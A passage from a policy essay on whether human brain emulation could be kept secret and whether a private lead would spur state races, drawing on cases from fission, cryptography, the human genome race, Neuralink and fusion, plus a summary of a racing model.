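In April 1978 the patent office issued secrecy orders on two privately developed inventions at the NSA's request. One was a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other was a cheap voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and three partners had designed in Seattle. Davida's chancellor protested in public, and the government withdrew the order on Davida's device in June. It withdrew the order on the scrambler in October, after press coverage and questions from Congress.

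The NSA then tried to persuade researchers to send it their papers before publication. From the early 1980s some did so voluntarily, but public research on cryptography kept growing. Export controls on encryption products lasted longer and had more effect. Until the government relaxed them around 2000, American companies often sold weakened versions of their software abroad.

British intelligence had kept the central idea secret much more successfully. James Ellis, a mathematician at the signals agency GCHQ, had worked out the principle of public-key encryption by 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a version of RSA in 1973. GCHQ did not reveal their work until 1997. But only GCHQ's own staff were bound to secrecy, and American academics found the same ideas within about six years of Ellis.

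### Could anyone hide emulation?

Secrecy failed in 1939 and in 1978 because the important ideas were already public or someone outside the agreement was about to publish them. Few people were involved in 1939, but the plan still failed because one group in Paris would not cooperate. A war made other scientists willing to cooperate, and scarce materials made the published ideas harder to use.

| Case | People who could do the work | Scarce materials | War | Decisive step already public | Did secrecy hold? |
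|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | a few laboratories | uranium, easy to get in small amounts | no | partly | no |
| Fission, 1940–45 | a few laboratories, then a vast project | enriched uranium and plutonium | yes | no | largely against Germany, not against the Soviet Union |
| Cryptography, 1977–78 | a few universities and inventors | none | no | yes | no |
| Emulation, 2026 | fewer than 500 | none | no | maps yes, working method not yet found | not yet tested |

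Emulation resembles cryptography more than fission in how hard it would be to keep secret. It requires brain tissue, microscopes and computers, which all have many other uses. The small workforce might help a government track everyone involved, but the experts are spread across several countries, and no single state can order all of them to keep quiet.

A leader could still hide late discoveries: how to infer a neuron's behavior from its image, the rules by which synapses change, and the settings that make a model match its animal. The secrecy around Fermi's graphite result shows that withholding one measurement can sometimes leave a rival on a slower path. In emulation, records of failed attempts could be nearly as valuable, because each test might take months in a laboratory.

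Such secrets might hold for a few years. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested a bomb four years after the United States. The academics needed about six years to match Ellis without knowing that he had succeeded. An emulation company that announced its success would give rivals the most useful hint, that the goal was reachable. Complete silence would be safer, though in such a small field colleagues might notice, as Flyorov did, if a leading group stopped publishing.

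### The person inside the secret

Secrecy would be most dangerous for the emulated person. A prisoner or a hospital patient has a body that an inspector can examine, and remembers what happened. An owner could erase an emulation's injuries and its memory of them by restarting it from an earlier state. If the owner also controlled the logs, nobody could later find out how many copies had run, for how long, or whether they had asked to stop.

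The owner would also have a reason to isolate the emulation, especially if it was a copy of a researcher who knew the secret method. An ordinary employee can resign and call a lawyer, but an emulation can send messages only through machines its owner runs. Even people with a duty to protect it might not know it existed. If a secret program scanned a Nectome client and ran the emulation, the client's family and the company's planned storage nonprofit might never find out.

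Existing protections for research subjects would not help much. The federal rules define a human subject as a living individual, and the donor is legally dead. A court could rule that the emulation counts as a living individual, but only if someone brought a case.

The American atomic program is a reason to doubt that officials would use secrecy only to protect national security. Between 1945 and 1947 its doctors injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, nearly all without informed consent. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official ordered staff to withhold documents on human experiments if their release might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The journalist Eileen Welsome identified several of the patients in 1993, when most had been dead for decades.

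A company could protect its method and still let outsiders check how it treated the emulated people it ran. It could send tamper-proof logs of every copy, restart and deletion to an independent trustee, and let a doctor or lawyer talk privately with any emulation. Neither step would reveal how the scan or the model worked. Outside checks would be harder in a secret state program, because the trustee would need a security clearance and could not tell the public what the logs contained. At best, emulated people there would have an inspector who reports to a court or legislature instead of to the agency running the program.

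## Would a private lead make other states race?

Whether a private leader publishes its work or hides it, foreign governments will estimate how far ahead it is, and some may start their own programs. They are *racing* if they hurry mainly because they fear that a rival will finish first. In the closest precedents, a private lead made governments speed up work they had already begun, but it did not prompt any government without a program to start one. This is less reassuring for human emulation, which no government has publicly begun, because the stakes are higher than they were in those cases.

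### How a lead could start a race

If a company emulated a mouse brain and the emulation passed tests, this would show that emulation can be done. Officials who grew cautious after the Human Brain Project failed would become less so, and rivals would learn which technical route to copy.

Rivals may also assume that the host government backs the leading company. A foreign analyst who looked into an American emulation company would find that an intelligence agency paid for much of the mouse map, and that US senators have proposed studying the nationalization of superintelligence. Americans make similar assumptions about China. *Powering U.S. Innovation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that public and private investment in Chinese fusion energy are hard to separate because much of the private money goes to state-owned companies. A rival that expects the host government to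 eventually seize the leading company has a reason to act as if that had already happened.

A private lead might also concentrate people and tools in one country. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so a company that hired the best fifty would leave other countries short of experts. Their governments might fund laboratories to keep some expertise at home, before anyone knew whether emulation would work, and other states could easily mistake this precaution for an attempt to race.

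### What could keep other governments calm

Publishing results openly removes one motive for racing, because governments don't need to duplicate work they can download. But it also lets more countries compete, since everyone starts from the leader's position. Openness should do more to reassure states that want the knowledge than states that want an advantage over others.

Foreign shareholders and customers would lose something if the leading company failed. Synchron, an American brain-implant company, has raised money from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and Australia's National Reconstruction Fund, according to Neurotech Reports. But neither country is a rival of the United States, and Washington would probably block a similar investment from China, whose government would need more reassurance.

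A company could also sell access to everyone if its host government agreed. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it wanted to sell them to China. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has withheld the export license since 2019. China has spent heavily on developing its own machines.

Finally, perhaps nobody will believe the leader. Eon's exaggerated claim to have uploaded a fly reached millions of people, but no government is known to have started a program in response. Disbelief is a poor long-term safeguard against a race, though, because if several companies make false claims, officials may dismiss a true one until the leader is far ahead, and then panic.

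### A worked example

How much a demonstration should worry a rival depends mainly on how often such demonstrations appear when there has been no important advance.

Suppose a state thinks there is a 2 percent chance that cheap human emulation is near. A company gives a demonstration of a kind that the state would see 90 percent of the time if emulation were near, and 30 percent of the time if it were not. Bayes' rule gives the new chance:

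0.02 × 0.90 / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.30) = 0.018 / 0.312 ≈ 6%

If the false-alarm rate were 1 percent instead of 30, the last term would shrink to 0.0098 and the chance would rise to about 65 percent.

Suppose that a rival program would cost $10 billion and would avoid a loss that the state values at $100 billion. The program is worth starting when the chance exceeds 10/100, or 10 percent, so the state should ignore the weak demonstration and respond to the strong one. The table changes one assumption at a time.

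| Demonstration and stakes | Chance that emulation is near | Chance needed to justify a program | Start one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% false alarms | 6% | 10% | no |
| 1% false alarms | 65% | 10% | yes |
| Two independent demonstrations, 30% false alarms each | 16% | 10% | yes |
| 30% false alarms, loss valued at $1 trillion | 6% | 1% | yes, and it should have started already |
| 1% false alarms, program has a one-in-ten chance of avoiding the loss | 65% | 100% | no |

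Two weak signals can justify a reaction when one would not, but only if they are independent. Several start-ups running the same public fly brain model would amount to one signal, and an official who counted each start-up separately would overreact.

The size of the feared loss matters as much as the evidence. A state that valued the loss at $1 trillion would have started a program when the probability was 2 percent, before any company acted. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter he had drafted with Szilard, warning President Roosevelt about a possible German atomic bomb. The evidence was thin and Germany never came close, but the possible loss was so great that even a small chance justified a program. If officials accepted Shulman's argument that cheap emulations could let one country disarm the others, they might reason the same way about emulation.

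The last row of the table is a reason not to race. A government that starts late, without the leader's staff or secret method, may spend $10 billion and still lose. It might do better to spend the money on negotiating a treaty, spying on the leader, or buying a stake in the leader's project.

### Celera and the human genome

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, later named Celera, would sequence the human genome in three years, with at least $300 million from the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer. The publicly funded Human Genome Project aimed to finish in 2005 and had sequenced 3 percent of the genome. Venter suggested that its scientists sequence the mouse genome instead and leave the human genome to him.

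Five days after the news broke, the governors of the charity Wellcome doubled the funding of the Sanger Centre in Cambridge, the project's main British laboratory, so that it could sequence a third of the genome (Sulston 2002). The public side could have given up instead. Sulston, the center's director, recalls in *The Common Thread* that American scientists feared Congress would stop paying for something a company was going to finish first. A Wellcome official thought at first that the governors would see no point in spending more.

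Sulston's team had prepared its request before anyone there had heard of Venter's plan, so Celera was less decisive than the timing suggests. In December 1994 Sulston had already urged Wellcome to let his laboratory speed up and cover most of the genome by 2001. Celera made the argument for speeding up more urgent.

Celera had a clearer effect on the timetable. In the fall of 1998 the project's leaders planned to complete a rough draft by December 2001. In March 1999 they moved the date to spring 2000, and US officials awarded $81.6 million to three large American centers. In the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*, those officials attributed the change to three years of successful pilot studies. Sulston said at the time that the hurry was largely to help medical research, according to the Progress Educational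 Trust's *Human genome project ahead of schedule*.

Sulston is franker in his book, where he writes that the leaders expected Celera to declare the genome complete within little more than a year, and that Congress was under real pressure to close the public effort. He strongly opposed Celera and had no reason to flatter it, so this account is more convincing. People still dispute whether the company brought forward the finished genome, as yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* explains, but it almost certainly brought forward the draft.

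The race to sequence the human genome was between a company and its own country's government, with a British charity on the government's side. Foreign governments did not race. Sulston had concluded by 1998 that France, Germany and Japan would only ever play a minor part, and the public project's new timetable reduced their laboratories' role further. The project's leaders concentrated the work in five large centers, four of them American. A German biologist who had fought his own government over free data release complained that the announcement of the new plan made his group seem unnecessary.

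Celera's work on the fruit fly genome suggests that much of the public scientists' fear was about who would control the data. Gerry Rubin of the University of California, Berkeley, had sequenced about a sixth of the fly genome when Venter offered to finish it with him. Rubin agreed at once, on condition that Celera put all the data in the public database. The company eventually did so, and no race followed. With the human genome, Celera would not accept unrestricted access, and the public project sped up. The cases also differ because Rubin knew he could not compete with Celera's machines, while the human project could.

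Perkin-Elmer profited from the race whichever side won. It sold the new sequencing machines to Celera's competitors at $300,000 each, and one public center ordered 125 of them. The company's chief executive, Tony White, later said, "The day after we announced Celera, we set off an arms race". His sequencing-equipment division sold more than $1 billion of products the following year. If a maker of fast brain-imaging microscopes started an emulation company, it would have the same incentive to alarm its customers.

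### Neuralink and China

China's policy on brain-computer interfaces is harder to interpret, because Chinese companies openly compare themselves with Neuralink. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Promoting the Innovative Development of the Brain-Computer Interface Industry* (2025), issued jointly by seven government bodies, calls for breakthroughs in the main technologies by 2027 and for China to have two or three globally influential companies by 2030. Its opening section presents the policy as a way to seize the opportunities of a new technological revolution and does not mention Neuralink.

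Li Yuan, who runs the state-backed company NeuCyber, told the Reuters reporter Laurie Chen in March 2026 that Neuralink was the benchmark for NeuCyber's newest implant, which was about three years behind. Semafor's *China ramps up brain computer interface push* (2026) describes state subsidies as an attempt to compete with Neuralink, though it adds that China's aging population made the push more urgent.

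The timing suggests that Neuralink's success did not cause the policy. On January 18, 2024, Chinese ministries completed the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Promoting the Innovative Development of Future Industries* (2024), which lists brain-computer interfaces among the products China should develop. Neuralink put its first implant into a person ten days later. The city government and local universities founded the Beijing institute behind NeuCyber in 2018, according to RNZ (2025), about two years after Elon Musk founded Neuralink. Neuralink was famous well before it operated on anyone, so it may have influenced these decisions, but no public document shows that it did.

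China also had its own researchers to build on. Foreign scientists contribute a small and shrinking share of Chinese work on brain-computer interfaces, according to CSET's *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research*. Neuralink probably gave Chinese officials and companies a target, and perhaps some urgency, for an industry they already wanted. NeuCyber has received about $29 million from the Beijing government, which looks modest for a race and is roughly a fortieth of what Neuralink has raised.

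The stronger evidence of racing is on the American side. In March 2026 Chinese regulators became the first in the world to approve an implanted interface for commercial use, made by the private Shanghai company Neuracle. That September, staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, cited China's policy and the approval to argue for a US national strategy (*Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, 2026). Senator Todd Young, who chairs the commission, told reporters that "China is moving strategic technologies like BCI faster than the United States can" (Axios, *Brain implants fuel U.S.-China bioscience rivalry*, 2026). Although American companies led in this technology, the argument for American government action against China came less than three years after Neuralink's first operation.

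Some of the commission staff's proposals, such as arranging for Medicare to pay for implants, would make sense even without a rival. But the staff also suggest telling the Food and Drug Administration to be more selective about halting early trials, partly to close the gap with countries such as China in how soon trials start. They say regulators should keep their safety standards, but a rival's timetable is a poor guide to when a brain implant is safe to test.

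The same paper shows why a foreign government might not regard American implant companies as independent. According to the paper, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the NIH drove the field for two decades. It also mentions soldiers controlling swarms of drones by thought. Its proposal closest to emulation is a digital model of neural circuits to help engineers choose better materials for implants.

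### Private fusion companies and China's state company

US fusion energy companies raised €2.41 billion between 2022 and 2025, according to *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026) by Fusion for Energy, the EU's fusion agency. That was 54 percent of the private money the agency identified across five major players. Chinese companies came second with about €1.5 billion.

ANS Nuclear Cafe's *China launches fusion-focused company* (2025) reports that China set up a state-owned fusion company in July 2025 with about $2.1 billion in capital. A co-founder of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the largest American fusion company, wrote in The Hill that the Chinese company was a direct competitor. Both companies plan to use a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic machine, with a newer type of superconductor that makes it more compact.

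The Chinese state would have been interested in fusion even without an American company's lead. The new company grew out of a state institute founded in 1965, which has more than 2,000 staff and has built over 20 research devices, according to a Chinese presentation on ITER's website (ITER, 2026). The ministries' policy of January 2024 had listed fusion as a future industry. Goodrich (2025) gives the motive in his title, *Fusion and China's Quest for Energy Independence*, and Yicai Global's *Chinese Power Stocks Soar After State-Backed Fusion Energy Firm Opens Shanghai Office* links the research to China's plan to cut carbon emissions.

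The American lead probably influenced how China pursued fusion and may have influenced when it did so. Commonwealth proved its main magnet technology in 2021. According to the Deccan Herald's *Clean limitless energy exists*, a Shanghai start-up later matched one of the company's engineering breakthroughs in much less time. After a successful demonstration, others knew the approach was worth copying and could skip testing some alternatives.

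Commonwealth Fusion Systems has cited China's fusion program in asking for US government help. Its chief executive testified to a House committee, and the company made its case in *How the US must respond to China's moves to win the fusion* (2025). He may well be right about the threat, but his company would benefit if Congress agreed. A private leader in brain emulation would have a similar reason to tell its government that a foreign program was catching up.

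| Private leader | What governments were already doing | What the lead changed | Did it cause the government's move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celera, 1998–2000 | a public genome project, begun in 1990 | earlier draft, fewer and larger centers | the speed-up, largely; the project, no |
| Neuralink, China's 2025 policy | a Beijing institute from 2018, a national priority by January 2024 | a benchmark and probably some urgency | probably a contributing cause |
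| US fusion companies, China's 2025 state company | state fusion research since 1965 | the choice of machine, possibly the timing | little evidence that it did |

If emulation follows these cases, a private lead would make governments spend more on what they already fund, such as mouse connectomes and brain implants. But all three cases are famous because governments responded, and a sample that included the private leads governments ignored would probably make racing look rarer. On the other hand, an army of emulations might threaten a rival's survival, which none of the three leaders did. A government that lost the genome race faced only restricted data and higher fees.

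### Sudden arrival and stolen copies

The effect of a race also depends on which technical problem is solved last. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that emulation is probably safer if it arrives sooner, because slower computers would make its impact more gradual. Hanson likewise thought delay would make the change more sudden. As long as one emulated person needed some 20,000 chips, at about $350 million a year, rivals would have time to respond before anyone could afford an emulated workforce.

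This argument seems to favor racing only if emulation arrives while computing power is still scarce. A race in brain science might bring emulation forward, but AI companies are already building computers for their own reasons. If computing power kept growing, the final breakthrough could still be sudden, since the missing method for working out how neurons behave could arrive with little warning.

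Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before scientists fully understand them, because more emulations would exist at the start. Presumably a larger and more varied group would make it harder for one owner or copies of one person to dominate.

In their view, whether open research reduces the danger depends on computer security. If owners can protect the machines that run emulations, openness makes emulation safer. If attackers can easily steal computing time, emulation is more likely to destabilize relations between countries, and openness may make matters worse. They tentatively expect that computers can be secured, so they favor open science and open-source software.

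Their condition is more likely to hold for the first human emulations than for later ones. A thief would find it hard to secretly use 20,000 tightly connected chips. Once an emulation could run on a few dozen, stolen time on ordinary data centers might be enough. An open project might therefore be safe while emulations are expensive to run but become dangerous later, and it could not take back what it had published.

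### Why knowing a rival's progress can raise the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model in which better intelligence about rivals often makes a race more dangerous, contrary to what governments usually assume. They designed it for AI, but say that it applies to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

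Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. The two balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams or more enmity mean less safety.

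When every team's capability is public, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second team. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, again up to a maximum of 1. If *e* = 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, it takes 30 percent of full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. The smaller its lead, the fewer precautions it can take without being overtaken.

The table applies the model's formulas with *μ* = 2, so the largest possible gap in capability counts for twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

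| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's strength, including their own. It is usually highest when every team's strength is public, but when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be higher when each team knows only its own. Halving the enmity lowers the risk in nearly every case, and so does having fewer teams. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

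These results depend on the strong assumptions that the race happens once, the winner takes everything, cutting precautions always saves time, and all teams are equally hostile. Real teams can watch one another for years and make agreements. Skipping mouse emulation might not save time, because a team that scanned a human brain too early could destroy the tissue and have to start again.

The model may also be too optimistic about emulation. Its teams hold back from taking risks because a disaster is as bad for them as for anyone. But much of the harm from a careless emulation would fall on the emulated person, who might wake up confused or in pain, while the team lost only some time. The team would therefore have less reason to be careful.

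A published ranking of emulation projects that showed two countries a few months apart might make both cut corners on safety. In that situation, a government would benefit more from knowing that a foreign laboratory follows a safety rule than from knowing how close it is to finishing.

### What a private leader could do

Independent validation would help other governments ignore false claims. A company could let outsiders run blind tests, as the Brain Preservation Foundation did for preserved brains. Protein scientists have held a blind contest since 1994, where teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. When AlphaFold 2, from Google's DeepMind, won in 2020, biologists quickly accepted the result.

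But a claim that passes a trustworthy test is harder for rivals to ignore. In the worked example, such a test lowers the false-alarm rate from 30 percent to 1 percent, which raises a rival's estimate that the claim is true from 6 percent to 65 percent. Within a year of AlphaFold 2's win at the CASP competition, an academic team published a method that approached its accuracy. Validation would prevent a race over something like Eon's fly, but a validated human emulation might start one. A leader who wants to be believed without starting a race would have to offer rivals something besides the test results.

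A company in the lead could offer others access. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code in 2021, and scientists around the world used it. When the company published AlphaFold 3 in 2024 without the code, several groups, including the Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance, built their own versions within months. Some would have done so anyway for commercial reasons. Still, the difference resembles the one at Celera, which shared its fly genome openly but restricted access to its human genome data.

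Shared ownership has worked well for data that several competitors need. In 1999 Wellcome and ten drug companies formed a consortium to find common differences between people's DNA, which Celera and others planned to sell. Wellcome contributed $14 million and each company $3 million, and the consortium put everything it found into a free public database. The companies did not want to pay for ten separate databases, and none of them expected to win a monopoly. Emulation companies might share the cost of recordings and test data, but they would be much less willing to share the method that gave one of them its lead.

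Uranium enrichment is a harder test of shared ownership, because rivals wanted enriched uranium for strategic power as well as profit. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop enrichment centrifuges together, and their joint company, Urenco, still operates. It gave West Germany a supply of nuclear fuel without a purely national enrichment program. But having more partners also meant there were more places where the technology could be stolen. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s, and Pakistan used them to make a bomb.

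Iran bought an indirect share of about 10 percent in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, in the same decade. After the 1979 revolution, Iran and France disputed the contract, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials have since cited this as a reason for enriching their own. A foreign shareholder in an emulation company would want to know what its shares would be worth if the host government blocked delivery, and the company alone could not give a convincing answer.

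International hosting would take the decision away from any single government. ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in France, belongs to the EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They signed the agreement in 2006, planned to switch the reactor on in 2016, and now expect to start research in 2034. Fusion for Energy counts €3.34 billion in EU funding, including €2.12 billion for ITER equipment, so the project has taken up much of Europe's effort. ITER did not stop China from founding its state fusion company or the United States from relying on private ones, partly because it was so slow.

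A private project in the lead cannot make treaties, but it could deposit copies of its scans and models with institutions in several countries, much as the world's main DNA databases share their data. Those databases, in the United States, Europe and Japan, have exchanged their contents daily for decades, so no government can cut the others off from the data. This arrangement would not work for a running human emulation, which needs a large computing cluster in one place and would therefore be under one government's control.
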